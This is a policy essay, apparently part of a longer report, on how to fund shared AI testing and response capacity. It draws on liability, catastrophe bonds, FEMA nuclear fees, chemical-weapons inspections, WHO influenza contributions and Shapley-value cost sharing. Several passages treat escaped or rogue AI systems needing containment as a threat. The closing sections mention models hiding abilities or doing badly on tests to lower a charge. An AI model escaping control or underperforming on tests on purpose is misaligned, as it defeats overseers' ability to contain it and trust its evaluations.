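Suppose the earlier example involves five developers, each of which can lose $800 billion. If one causes the $5 trillion catastrophe, the five can pay $4 trillion between them. Victims would still be $1 trillion short, but much better off than if only the developer responsible paid. The developer deciding on the $2 billion measure still gains only $0.8 billion from it, but the other four now gain $3.2 billion between them. It would therefore be worth their while to cover the missing $1.2 billion or press the first developer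 to adopt the measure. But each of the four would prefer the other three to pay, and competitors may not see enough of one another's safety work to know what to ask for.

Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI products. A developer could therefore adopt an excellent safety measure without reducing its share. The pool might also shrink when victims need it, since a major AI disaster could reduce the value of every AI company at once.

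Companies might take more risks if others share the bill, so Friedman would require the responsible company to exhaust its own funds first. Friedman also sees a case for exceptions, such as for a company on the verge of a major safety breakthrough, and suggests that payouts could then be loans that the company must repay. The arrangement depends on liability law, because if courts seldom hold developers liable, there is little for the others to share.

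An AI superfund would charge a group of companies without waiting for one of them to fail. Frazier takes the idea from Vermont's Climate Superfund Act. Under that act, companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over about two decades each pay a share of the state's climate costs. Vermont plans to spend the money on repairing damage and preparing for future disasters.

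The AI version would recover public money spent after harms such as a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Frazier would also charge large companies for some of the social costs of replacing workers with AI. The fund would therefore mainly provide compensation, more to governments than to individual victims. It could pay to prepare for the next incident if a legislature followed Vermont's spending rules, but it would not pay for a team before the first one. It might also discourage risky releases if companies expected the charge and believed that safer conduct would reduce it.

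Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than it looks because a few companies dominate the market. In 2024, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run. But the number of models or users a company has is weak evidence of whether its models helped the attackers. Frazier acknowledges that it is a big assumption that attacks can be traced to AI, and that Vermont's approach faces constitutional objections because it charges companies for conduct that was legal at the time. A levy collected in advance would avoid much of the dispute over past conduct.

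Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers sell bonds through a separate legal entity, which would hold investors' money in safe assets. In normal years the developer pays the investors a high return. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.

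The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million in cover, which is at most 0.01% of the $5 trillion loss in the example. The article treats this amount as a starting point and suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most 0.1% of the loss.

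The bonds pay mainly for compensation. They would also encourage safety through an index of each developer's safety practices, which would raise or lower the return the developer has to offer. This incentive would be weak at the initial scale, since a developer paying $10 million a year cannot save $1.2 billion by improving its score. It would also depend on how well the index measures care. Shavell shows that an insured party has no financial reason to take care if the insurer covers its loss in full but cannot observe how careful it is.

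One version of the bond could help during an emergency by paying out on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set limit, without waiting for a court. The money could pay for extra engineers within days, but they would need a trained team to join. Spending the same $50 million a year directly would cover about 60% of IFP's full testing centre.

### Nuclear operators pay for off-site readiness

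US nuclear operators have paid for public emergency planning since the 1990s. A plant's owner prepares the site for accidents, while state and local governments must be ready to warn and protect people outside it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the governments' plans, helps improve them and assesses a joint exercise around each plant every two years. FEMA (1995) set fees for operators to recover the full amount it spent on this work, and Congress later created a dedicated Radiological Emergency Preparedness Fund through Public Law 105-276.

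The rules in FEMA (2021) require the fees to recover at least 100% of what the agency expects to commit to the programme. Each site pays a charge based on the average staff time and contractor cost of its exercises, spread over two years, plus an equal share of the rest of the programme's budget. That share covers reviewing plans, training, technical help for local governments and responding to actual emergencies. New York's AI charge does not cover emergency response.

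FEMA bills operators in the first quarter of the fiscal year and expects payment within 30 days. It can use federal debt-collection powers against an operator that does not pay. The charge continues until the start of the fiscal year after the nuclear regulator agrees that a site no longer needs off-site planning.

OpenOMB's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program*, a copy of a federal budget schedule, projects $30 million in collections and $51.1 million in total resources. It also holds back $30 million and releases $37.8 million that was previously unavailable, which suggests that FEMA spends fees a year after collecting them. If so, the programme has a buffer against late payment. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), approved a fiscal 2027 schedule for the account in August, so the arrangement has outlasted several changes of government.

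The fee is a good precedent for funding preparedness but a poor one for encouraging safety. An operator that makes its reactor safer still pays the same flat share, and the exercise part of the fee depends on FEMA's workload rather than the chance of an accident. Reducing that chance is left to safety rules for the plant itself. Taxpayers also still bear some of the costs, because FEMA does not charge for work by the other federal agencies involved. Nuclear plants are unusually easy to bill because they need licences and cannot move, whereas a frontier developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another.

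### Chemical weapons and the possessor-pays rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar principle to governments. Under paragraph 16 of its *Article IV*, a state that owns chemical weapons must pay to destroy them. It must also pay for international inspectors to verify their storage and destruction, unless the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) decides otherwise. Article V has a matching rule for the factories that made the weapons. Verification is closer to monitoring than to emergency response, but it is a standing service that every member relies on.

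The early record was disappointing. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, compared what the OPCW expected from possessor states with what it received:

| Period | Expected ($m) | Invoiced ($m) | Collected ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 2001 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 2002 (to June; invoices to February) | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
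| Total | 26.1 | 15.5 | 13.5 |

Amounts are in 2001 dollars, and many payments relate to invoices from earlier years. The OPCW eventually collected 87% of what it invoiced, so outright refusal was not the main difficulty. Possessors planned for more destruction, and therefore more inspection, than took place. The OPCW also sent some invoices late or with mistakes. The United States and Russia often took several years to pay because both had trouble finding money in their budgets.

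These late payments by states with chemical weapons contributed to cuts in inspections, as did unpaid membership dues and staff costs that the OPCW had underestimated. In 2001 the OPCW carried out 200 of 293 planned inspections. It cut inspections of commercial chemical plants first, because nobody reimbursed it for those, and completed only 75 of the 132 planned.

Possessors also argued about what counted as a cost. Kelle (2007), in *From Paper to Reality*, describes a dispute over how to charge for an inspector's day, which lasted through the organisation's first three annual conferences. The big possessors secured a formula that divided an inspector's annual salary by 365 instead of by the number of days worked. If an inspector works 220 days a year, that cuts the daily charge by about 40%. The compromise added eight or ten inspector-days per inspection for planning and writing reports,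 but the regular budget, which all members fund, covered whatever the possessors avoided. Kelle calls the sums almost negligible compared with the cost of destroying the weapons, which suggests that payers may contest even small bills if the rules leave room for it.

Income from possessors also varied sharply. US reimbursements fell from €3.5 million in fiscal 2018 to about €350,000 in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021). The United States, the last state with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in 2023 (OPCW, 2024). Reimbursements fell from €1.69 million in 2023 to €0.12 million in 2024, when members' regular contributions were €76.4 million (OPCW, 2025).

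In one sense the rule worked as intended, since the income disappeared along with the weapons, but the organisation still needs inspectors. For example, it expects to need substantially more money to establish the full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme. If an AI response team depended on a charge for measured danger, its income could likewise fall after a few quiet years while the chance of an unexpected incident remained.

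### Objections

The most common practical objection is that nobody can measure AI risk well enough to charge for it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers lack the data on the frequency and severity of losses that they need to set prices, and proposes a federal incident database to supply it. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to check their customers' security.

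This objection is serious for a corrective charge but much less so for a readiness levy. FEMA recovers its costs without estimating the chance of a meltdown at each plant, and legislators could likewise base a readiness levy on a simple quantity. Even a corrective charge can tolerate some error. In the worked example, the $2 billion measure is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.04 percentage points, so an estimate of 0.1 points could be nearly two and a half times too high and still justify the measure. It is harder to check that a developer has really adopted the measure and that it works outside the laboratory.

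Developers may also pass the charge on to customers. This partly serves Pigou's purpose, because a higher price leads buyers to use less of a dangerous product or choose a safer one. A developer charged more for being careless will find it hard to pass on the full amount if careful rivals can undercut it. A uniform levy is easier to pass on, but it is small. If the industry's sales were $50 billion a year, recovering $84 million would add less than 0.2% to prices. Still, passing on the charge weakens the claim that a levy makes wrongdoers pay, since hospitals and schools that buy AI services may bear part of it.

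A moral worry is that companies will treat payment as permission. An executive who has paid for the response team may feel entitled to release a model that might cause an incident. The two precedents keep payment separate from permission. A nuclear operator that pays FEMA must still satisfy the safety regulator, and a state that pays for weapons inspectors must still destroy its weapons. Paying New York's charge does not excuse a developer from its other duties either. The danger is greater where safety rules are weak or absent, because the charge may then be the only consequence a company faces. That is another reason to prefer Shavell's combination of tools over a charge alone.

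Whether small entrants should pay is a harder question. If companies split a fixed budget equally, a share that is trivial for a large company may be a serious burden for a start-up, so New York's exemption for smaller companies makes sense. The Future of Life Institute's bill uses the same computing threshold as New York's law, and the institute says start-ups fall outside it. Exemptions protect competition, but they may excuse the companies with the weakest incentives. A developer with only $1 billion to lose would gain $1 million from the $2 billion measure in the example.

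Requiring every developer to hold enough assets to pay for a catastrophe would go too far. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out owners who could easily afford the expected losses. It would be better to exempt small AI companies from most of a readiness levy, but hold any that train a dangerous model to the same safety rules as large ones.

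The remaining objection is that the most dangerous actors will not pay. A terrorist group will not register with a state office. A foreign developer needs to comply with New York's charge if it sells there, but otherwise has little reason to. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are especially difficult because their makers cannot recall copies and may earn nothing from one that later does harm.

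The Future of Life Institute would hold developers of open-weight models strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, including harm from versions that other people have modified. Frazier makes a similar argument about misuse, comparing AI developers to carmakers, who are liable for defective designs but not for accidents that are solely the driver's fault. These rules cover developers who made a criminal's work easier, but only those a court can reach, which excludes state laboratories and foreign companies with no assets in the country.

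The chemical weapons record suggests that costs nobody can be assigned fall largely on voluntary contributors. States that possessed chemical weapons paid for inspections of their declared stockpiles, but the OPCW paid for much of its investigation in Syria from voluntary contributions, including $10.3 million from the United States in fiscal 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI response team would likewise have to deal with models whose makers had never paid into its budget. It is fair to charge the developers who can be made to pay for the readiness their own models require, but charging them for the readiness other developers' models require would need a different justification.

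## Should those who are protected, or who profit, pay?

When nobody can charge the maker of a dangerous model, the obvious next payers are the beneficiaries, who fall into two groups. The public, banks, utilities and other countries benefit from preparedness because it protects them. Companies that build AI into their products, users of those products, and the developers' investors benefit from AI itself.

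The reasons for charging the two groups differ as well. The protected receive a service, so their bill resembles an insurance premium. Those who gain from AI enjoy the rewards of an activity that endangers other people, and it seems unfair for them to keep all the rewards while others pay for the precautions. The choice of group can reverse the verdict on a particular payer:

| Party | If the protected pay | If those who gain from AI pay |
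|---|---|---|
| Rural hospital that uses no AI | Pays a share | Pays nothing |
| Bank that runs AI agents | Pays a large share | Pays a share |
| Foreign fund that owns shares in a developer | Pays little | Pays a large share |
| Poor country with few AI users | Pays a share | Pays almost nothing |

A hospital is a hard case for charging those who are protected, because it would be paying for defence against a danger that brings it no benefit. But burglary victims also pay for the police through their taxes, and few of them think they should be exempt.

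### Charging people what protection is worth to them

In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging each user of a public good in proportion to its value to that user. Suppose enlarging a response team would cost $80 million a year. The extra capacity is worth $60 million to a group of banks, $30 million to electricity utilities and $10 million to hospitals. No group would buy it alone, because even the banks would lose $20 million. But the total value is $100 million, so the purchase is worthwhile for the three together. Lindahl's rule sets each share as

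share = cost × own value ÷ total value

The banks pay $48 million, the utilities $24 million and the hospitals $8 million. Their net gains are $12 million, $6 million and $2 million, so all three should vote for the purchase. If the purchase were worth less than $80 million to them in total, no division of the bill could leave all three better off.

But only the banks know what the team is worth to them. If they claim $40 million and the others are honest, the claims total exactly $80 million, so the team still gets its money and the banks save $8 million. Likewise, the utilities could claim $10 million and pay $10 million, and the hospitals could claim that the team is worthless to them and pay nothing. But if all three understate their values, the claims total only $50 million and nobody hires the team. The temptation to understate grows with the number of payers, because one false claim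 among thousands is very unlikely to prevent the purchase.

In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke worked out how to remove the incentive to lie, by having each party pay only the part of the cost that the other parties' claims leave uncovered. The banks would then owe $40 million whether they claimed $50 million or $60 million, so understating their claim would gain them nothing. The utilities would owe $10 million and the hospitals nothing. These payments would raise only $50 million, so someone else, probably the taxpayer, would have to cover the other $30 million.

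Even an honest hospital may not know what protection against a rogue AI system is worth to it. A government could instead base each payment on something measurable, such as a bank's assets or a utility's sales. This would prevent false claims about what protection is worth, but a hospital with excellent backups might pay as much as a careless one.

Lindahl's rule also measures value by what people would pay, which depends on how much money they have. A poor hospital may offer only $1 million because its budget is small, even if an attack would kill as many patients there as at a rich one. Under the rule, poor hospitals pay little, but their patients' safety also counts for little in deciding how much capacity to buy.

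### When the protected can act more cheaply

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that preventing harm to one party harms the other. Keeping a rancher's cattle off a farmer's land, for example, saves crops but harms the rancher and reduces the supply of meat. Coase thought the law should avoid whichever harm is more serious, rather than assume it must restrain the party that causes the damage.

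In Coase's example, herds of one, two, three and four steers destroy 1, 3, 6 and 10 tons of crops a year, worth $1 a ton. If the rancher must pay for the damage, the third steer costs an extra $3, and the rancher will keep it only if its meat is worth more than that. If the rancher owes nothing, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the third steer removed, so keeping it means giving up $3. Liability therefore changes who is richer but not the size of the herd. A fence costs $9 a year, so it is worth building once there are four steers, which would destroy $10 of crops a year.

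This result requires bargaining to cost nothing. Thousands of hospitals cannot negotiate with each developer, and nobody knows in advance which hospitals an escaped model would attack. Coase did not think real bargaining was free. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* explains that economists were drawn to the first four sections of Coase's article, which fill seven and a half of its 44 pages, and took less interest in the details of the rest. It adds that the legal cases in those later sections make more sense when bargaining is costly.

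Coase's reasoning supports charging the protected in two situations. The first is when a few parties can bargain easily. A dozen large banks and three cloud companies could agree on subscriptions to an incident-warning service, and the government would have little reason to impose a charge. The second is when the potential victim can prevent harm more cheaply than others can. Suppose a water company saves $2 million a year by letting AI agents run its pumps over the internet, but guarding that connection costs a shared response team $3 million a year. Disconnecting the pumps would save $1 million a year overall. The water company has no reason to do so if developers pay for the guarding, but it would if it had to pay the $3 million itself.

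The party that can prevent harm at the lower cost does not always have to pay for preventing it. Coase describes a field that earns the farmer $2 a year, but where the rancher owes $3 for damaged crops. Both gain if the rancher pays the farmer, say, $2.50 to leave it unplanted. Similarly, developers could pay the water company $2.5 million to disconnect its pumps, which would leave both better off than if the developers paid for guarding. We can decide what should happen to the pumps on grounds of efficiency, but we have to consider fairness to decide who should pay for it.

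Coase's cattle example suggests two problems with relying on the protected to pay. The farmer will never pay more than $9, because a fence costs that much. Large banks that can build good defences will similarly refuse to pay more than those defences would cost, which may leave hospitals and small towns with most of the bill. Coase also concedes that a rancher might enlarge the herd to extract a bigger payment, but he regards this as bargaining before the deal, with no lasting effect. A developer that built a more dangerous model to be paid for restraint could cause a catastrophe before any deal was reached.

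### General taxation

Countries pay for armies out of general taxes because an army protects everyone within the borders and nobody can opt out. The same reasoning applies to a team that stops escaped models. Taxation avoids false claims about what protection is worth to people, since the government doesn't ask them. Taxes can also pay for the response to models whose makers nobody can find, and the money doesn't disappear when a developer goes bankrupt. By contrast, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons charged states that possessed chemical weapons, and its income from those charges fell as the stockpiles shrank.

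The sums per person are tiny. IFP's full US testing centre would cost $84 million a year, or about 25 cents per resident. Taxes also discourage some work and investment, but even if that cost the economy another 25 cents for each dollar raised, the total would be only about 31 cents per person.

Letting developers pay nothing for readiness would do little to make them less careful, because a levy this small would hardly change their behaviour and a separate corrective charge still could. The better objection to tax funding is that it is unfair, because a cleaner's taxes would help pay for precautions against a product that enriches its owners. Tax money is also less stable than the comparison with armies suggests. CAISI, for example, depends on yearly votes in Congress.

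The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to House appropriators in April 2026 to ask for more money for CAISI and its parent agency, NIST. They cited NIST's expertise in measurement and its century of developing technical standards impartially. They also argued that federal AI rules will need sound test methods, and that better testing would strengthen public trust and American competitiveness.

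Impartiality and expertise are good reasons to have a public body do the testing, but they don't justify taxpayer funding, since a compulsory levy could support the same body. Competitiveness is an even weaker reason for taxpayer funding, because much of the gain would go to companies that could pay for the testing themselves. The signatories include the software company Workday and a software trade association, both of which represent businesses that would benefit from trusted standards.

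### Tax credits for developers' own safety work

A tax credit would also move costs from developers to taxpayers, but it would mostly fund companies' security research rather than shared preparedness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes letting companies deduct 25% of their qualifying spending on AI security research from their tax bills. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with sensitive details removed) and maintain a public safety policy. The credit would expire after ten years.

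The group worries that commercial pressure crowds out safety work. It cites OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20% of its computing power to a new safety team, which the company disbanded less than a year later. A credit that rewards rising budgets might encourage companies to keep such promises longer.

The proposal leaves open whether the credit applies only to the increase in a developer's spending or to all its qualifying spending once it has beaten last year's total. A developer that raised its spending from $100 million to $101 million would receive $250,000 under the first version and $25.25 million under the second. Under the second version, a single company with a research budget of $336 million would cost taxpayers as much as IFP's entire testing centre.

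The credit might still fail to change the decisions that matter most. The $2 billion safety measure described earlier saved its developer only $0.8 billion in expected losses. Even if the whole measure qualified as research, a 25% credit would reduce its cost to $1.5 billion, and the developer would still reject it. The credit would have to reach 60% for the developer to break even.

Taxpayers would get some shared benefit, because published research is a public good, but no response team, exercises or reserves. The eight qualifying fields also include bias and human-AI collaboration, which are worthwhile but have little to do with most catastrophes. Where money is limited, funding a public testing centre directly is a surer way to buy preparedness.

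### Ability to pay and the climate debate

Philosophers have spent decades on a similar question about climate change. Shue defends three principles in *Global environment and international inequality*. First, those who have gained an unfair advantage by imposing burdens on others without their consent should take on extra burdens to correct it. Second, when everyone must contribute to a common effort, those with the most should normally contribute the most. Third, when resources are plentiful, everyone should be guaranteed enough for a decent life.

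Shue illustrates the second principle with three parties whose incomes are $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, in a case where survival costs $750 a year. A flat contribution of one third would leave the poorest party with $600, too little to survive, and the other two comfortably above the minimum, even though the equal rate sounds fair. Shue concludes that people who lack essentials should not bear the costs of even their own cooperation.

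That conclusion matters for AI because the weakest link in containing an escaped model may be a poor country. Charging that country for protection would be unfair on Shue's account, but leaving it unprotected would endanger everyone else. Richer countries therefore have reasons of both fairness and self-interest to pay for its training and equipment.

Shue's principles can assign different shares to rich countries. In *Distributing the burdens of climate change*, Page (2008) imagines a world in which a few countries cause climate change while many others are just as wealthy but emit little. An ability-to-pay rule would charge them all the same, which seems too lenient on the polluters. The actual situation for AI is close to this. The United States and China are home to most frontier developers, while Norway is rich and has none of the leading ones. A contribution rule would charge Norway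 very little, and an ability-to-pay rule would charge it a lot. A rule based on profit would also charge Norway, because its sovereign wealth fund owns shares in large American technology companies.

Contribution is also harder to measure for AI than for climate change. Page observes that a tonne of a given greenhouse gas has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted, which makes it fairly straightforward to divide responsibility among countries. AI danger has no such unit, since a small model with a flaw may be more dangerous than a large one without it. Rules based on benefit or ability to pay therefore have a practical advantage for AI that they lack for climate change.

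*Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (Caney, 2010) keeps the polluter-pays principle but shows that it leaves some costs unassigned. Some polluters are dead, some warming may have natural causes, and some emissions come from poor people who need them to live. Caney calls the harm from these sources the Remainder. AI has its own Remainder, which is the harm from old models whose developers went bankrupt, laboratories that no court can reach, and small companies that a levy exempts.

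Caney argues that the wealthy should pay for the Remainder even though it isn't their fault. The poor and the victims aren't at fault either, so someone innocent will bear the cost whatever happens, and the wealthy can do so without giving up anything essential. Caney asks more of those whose wealth arose in ways that endangered the climate, because they can't object that they came by it justly. They can still object, as anyone can, that taxes limit freedom or slow growth.

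This is a reason to make developers and their investors help pay for readiness against dangers from other people's models. They did not cause those dangers, but they are rich, and their wealth comes from an industry that creates dangers of the same kind. The argument is weaker for AI than for climate because it depends on the wealth having come from wrongdoing. Caney has excessive emissions in mind, and it is much less clear that a developer who tests carefully and releases a useful model has wronged anyone. Ability to pay is a sounder basis for charging such a developer.

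Page defends the principle that those who profit should pay, and considers the objection that people often cannot refuse a benefit. *Benefiting at the Expense of Climate Change* (Page, 2024) illustrates the objection with a quotation about a man who finds that someone has cleaned his shoes and can hardly do anything except put them on. The objection applies to a nurse whose hospital software gained an AI feature in an overnight update, but not to an investor who chose to profit from AI by buying shares in a developer. *Give it up for climate change* (Page, 2012) favours a version of the principle based on unjust enrichment, which would fit the investor's case better than the nurse's.

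In the 2008 article, Page combines all three principles in stages. Ability to pay determines who must contribute. Past benefit sets each payer's provisional share, and responsibility for the problem then raises or lowers it. Suppose a poor country is exempt from a $90 million bill, and two rich ones have received 60% and 40% of the gains from AI. Their provisional shares are $54 million and $36 million. If only the first hosts frontier developers, its share might rise to $65 million and the other's fall to $25 million.

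The size of that last adjustment is a matter of judgement, and Page criticises an Oxfam index of climate finance for weighting responsibility and ability equally without giving a reason. Oxfam also exempted every country below 0.9 on the UN's human development scale. Portugal scored 0.904 one year and 0.897 the next, so a trivial change in score could decide whether it paid a full share or nothing. A charge that rises gradually above the threshold would avoid this jump.

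### Manufacturers pay towards pandemic influenza preparedness

The World Health Organization already collects money for shared preparedness from companies that profit but did not cause the danger. Countries send samples of new influenza viruses to the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network of public laboratories that WHO coordinates. These laboratories prepare virus strains that manufacturers use to make vaccines. Before 2011, the countries that supplied the viruses often could not obtain or afford those vaccines, according to *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*, notes by the activist network People's Health Movement. After a dispute that peaked in 2007, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

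Under the framework, manufacturers of influenza vaccines, diagnostics and drugs who use the network must together pay an annual sum equal to half its running costs. WHO put those costs at about $56.5 million in 2010, so the contribution is roughly $28 million. The running costs determine only the size of the payment, and the money goes to improving pandemic preparedness and response, mostly in countries where these are weak. Between 2014 and 2017, WHO used $57 million of it to strengthen capacity globally and in 72 countries (WHO 2021).

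The framework says only that companies should divide the total transparently and equitably, according to their "nature and capacities". WHO's director-general sets each company's amount in consultation with an advisory group, and both work with industry on the details. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* explains that WHO sends out a questionnaire every year to find out who owes money. It goes to existing contributors, companies and institutions that do influenza research, and everyone recorded in WHO's tracking system as having received virus samples.

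Manufacturers have no vote on how WHO spends the money. The director-general decides, advised by the same advisory group. Its 18 independent experts come from three member states in each WHO region. The director-general and the group must "interact with" manufacturers, and separate technical experts review proposed projects every two years. The World Health Assembly, where governments sit, oversees the arrangement.

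Companies also contribute in kind. WHO's *Influenza* (2024) describes binding contracts under which firms that receive virus samples promise to deliver a set percentage of their pandemic vaccines or drugs to WHO when a pandemic comes. In an equivalent contract for AI, developers and cloud companies would promise engineers, computing power or model access during an emergency. Such promises could cost little in years without an emergency, though responders would need to rehearse using the promised resources.

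The framework has leverage over manufacturers partly because they need the samples and WHO can trace who received them. An AI testing institute might have similar leverage over companies that want its test results or incident warnings. It would have no leverage over companies that want only a response team's protection, because they get that without paying.

Even so, WHO has had trouble collecting what companies owe. A 2014 report on the framework showed that companies were not meeting their obligations, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Influenza Preparedness Report Shows Companies Not Fulfilling Obligations* (2014). In 2017 the World Health Assembly was still asking the director-general to encourage manufacturers to pay on time.

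The total contribution has also stayed the same, although the framework provides for it to change with the network's running costs. By 2018 the People's Health Movement was citing an estimate of $122 million for those costs, half of which would be $61 million. In November 2024 the contribution was still $28 million, or 23% of the 2018 estimate, and inflation had reduced its real value. An AI levy meant to cover a share of a testing centre's costs could also fall behind those costs unless the law requires someone to recalculate it every year.

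## By what formula can the bill be divided?

WHO's rule that manufacturers pay for influenza preparedness according to their "nature and capacities" could justify almost any split, so an AI levy needs a more exact formula. Even when everyone agrees on who should pay, the choice of formula can change one payer's bill more than fivefold.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, need testing and response capacity. A's models are dangerous mainly in the hands of hackers, so A needs a cybersecurity testing team costing $20 million a year. B's models could also help someone make a pathogen, which adds $30 million for a biology laboratory. C's models can also run for weeks without supervision, which adds $60 million for engineers who can trace and contain an escaped system. If each built its own capacity, they would spend $20 million, $50 million and $110 million, or $180 million in all. C's facility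 can serve all three, so sharing it would cut the total to $110 million.

Economists call this an airport problem, because a runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves the smaller ones.

### Equal shares, revenue shares and the Shapley value

Equal shares charge each developer $36.67 million. The rule needs only a list of payers, but A would pay $16.67 million more than its own team would cost. *Airport Problems* (2014) rules this out by requiring that nobody pay more than they would alone. The stand-alone test extends this requirement to groups, so that no group should owe more in total than it would cost to serve itself. A and B could share B's $50 million facility, but equal shares charge them $73.33 million between them. They are subsidising C, and in a voluntary scheme they would have good reason to leave.

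Proportional shares divide the bill by a measure of company size, such as revenue. If A, B and C have 10%, 30% and 60% of the industry's revenue, they pay $11 million, $33 million and $66 million. This split passes the stand-alone test because A and B together pay $44 million, less than the $50 million their own facility would cost. But it passes partly by luck, since a company's revenue doesn't determine how much capacity it needs. If C had only half of the revenue, A and B would together owe $55 million, and the split would fail the test.

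The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, starts from what each party adds to the cost. Imagine the developers joining one at a time, each paying for whatever extra capacity it makes necessary. The last to join might pay nothing, so the rule averages over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds ($m) | B adds ($m) | C adds ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 30 | 60 |
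| A, C, B | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| Average | 6.67 | 21.67 | 81.67 |

Three developers can join in only six orders, but twenty could join in more than two quintillion. Fortunately there is a shortcut. Littlechild and Owen's *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973) covers cases where serving a group costs the same as serving its largest member. In those cases, a simple rule that somebody had already proposed for airport landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value. The users of each part of the facility split its cost equally:

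A = 20/3 = 6.67

B = 20/3 + 30/2 = 21.67

C = 20/3 + 30/2 + 60 = 81.67

All three developers share the cost of the cybersecurity team, B and C share the cost of the biology laboratory, and C alone pays for the containment engineers. In cases like this one, this division always passes the stand-alone test.

*The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* (Dubey, 1982) lists properties that a fair division of runway costs should have and proves that only the Shapley value has them all. People who prefer other properties can reach other answers. *Aircraft Landing Fees* (Littlechild and Thompson, 1977) also derives rules of thumb from the nucleolus, a method that makes the smallest saving of any group as large as possible. The nucleolus would charge A $10 million, B $20 million and C $80 million. *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* (Tijs and Driessen, 1986) surveys methods of both kinds and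 adds a new one. For the three developers, the choice between the Shapley value and the nucleolus matters much less than the choice between either of them and equal shares.

### What each rule rewards

Suppose C finds a way to make its models easier to contain, which cuts the cost of the facility from $110 million to $100 million. C would save $3.33 million under equal shares, $6 million under revenue shares, and the full $10 million under the Shapley value. The Shapley value therefore gives the developer with the greatest needs the strongest reason to reduce them. The incentive works less well for B. If B's needs fell from $50 million to $40 million, C's needs would keep the cost of the facility at $110 million, but B would pay $5 million less and C would pay $5 million more.

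A levy of this size would hardly change developers' safety decisions under any formula, so the choice of formula matters more for fairness and for keeping payers in the scheme.

Equal shares reward mergers. If B and C merged, their combined bill would fall from $73.33 million to $55 million, and A's would rise by the $18.33 million they saved. Under the Shapley value, the merged company would save only $3.33 million. Under revenue shares, the merger would not change anyone's bill, which is an advantage in an industry where companies often buy one another. But revenue shares reward low sales, so a developer that trained a very dangerous model and kept it for internal use could pay almost nothing.

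The Shapley value has two practical problems. First, somebody has to decide what each developer needs, and developers know more about their models than the people billing them. If C persuaded the authorities that its models were no more dangerous than B's, its charge would fall from $81.67 million to $21.67 million, and nobody would build the containment team. Second, the example assumes that one developer's use of the facility leaves it free for the others. That is roughly true of test methods, but not of response engineers. When developers use up capacity, their costs add instead of overlapping, so it makes more sense to charge each developer for the hours it reserves.

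### Choosing a levy base

Legislators who cannot observe need directly have to charge in proportion to something else. The main candidates for a levy base differ in how easily officials can measure them, how they affect conduct, and how easily a company can avoid them:

| Levy base | Measurement | Effect on conduct | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Easy for a whole company, hard for AI sales alone | Slight | Bundling AI with other products |
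| Training compute | Fairly easy with access to records | Discourages large training runs, including some safety training | Copying abilities from another company's model |
| Model capability | Hard, and only as good as the tests | Discourages dangerous abilities, and perhaps useful ones | Hiding abilities during tests |
| Incident record | Easy to count, hard to compare | Encourages fewer incidents or fewer reports | Not reporting |
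| Assessed risk | Hardest | Rewards better safeguards, if assessors can recognise them | Showing assessors only the best practices |

California and New York already use revenue and computing power to decide which companies their AI laws cover. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the two laws use the same thresholds for both. Companies and regulators will have to track both quantities anyway, so a levy based on them would require little extra record-keeping.

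If the bill is divided by revenue, the main difficulty is deciding which revenue counts. A search company might earn $300 billion a year, 5% of it from AI, while a specialist AI company earns $30 billion, all from AI. If all revenue counts, the search company pays ten times as much as the specialist. If only AI revenue counts, it pays half as much as the specialist, and it can pay even less by giving its AI away inside products that earn money from advertising. New York's threshold avoids this problem by counting all revenue.

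Computing power is closer to the source of the danger, but a levy on it can penalise the wrong things. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York's count of computing power includes the original training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A levy on the same count would charge a developer for extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and would charge less to a company that found a more efficient way to train an equally dangerous model.

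A charge based on capability would more closely reflect the preparedness each model requires, since a model that cannot help with pathogens creates no need for a biology laboratory. But the institute funded by the charge would also provide the tests that determine it, and a developer could save money by making its model do badly on them, which would corrupt the results that responders rely on.

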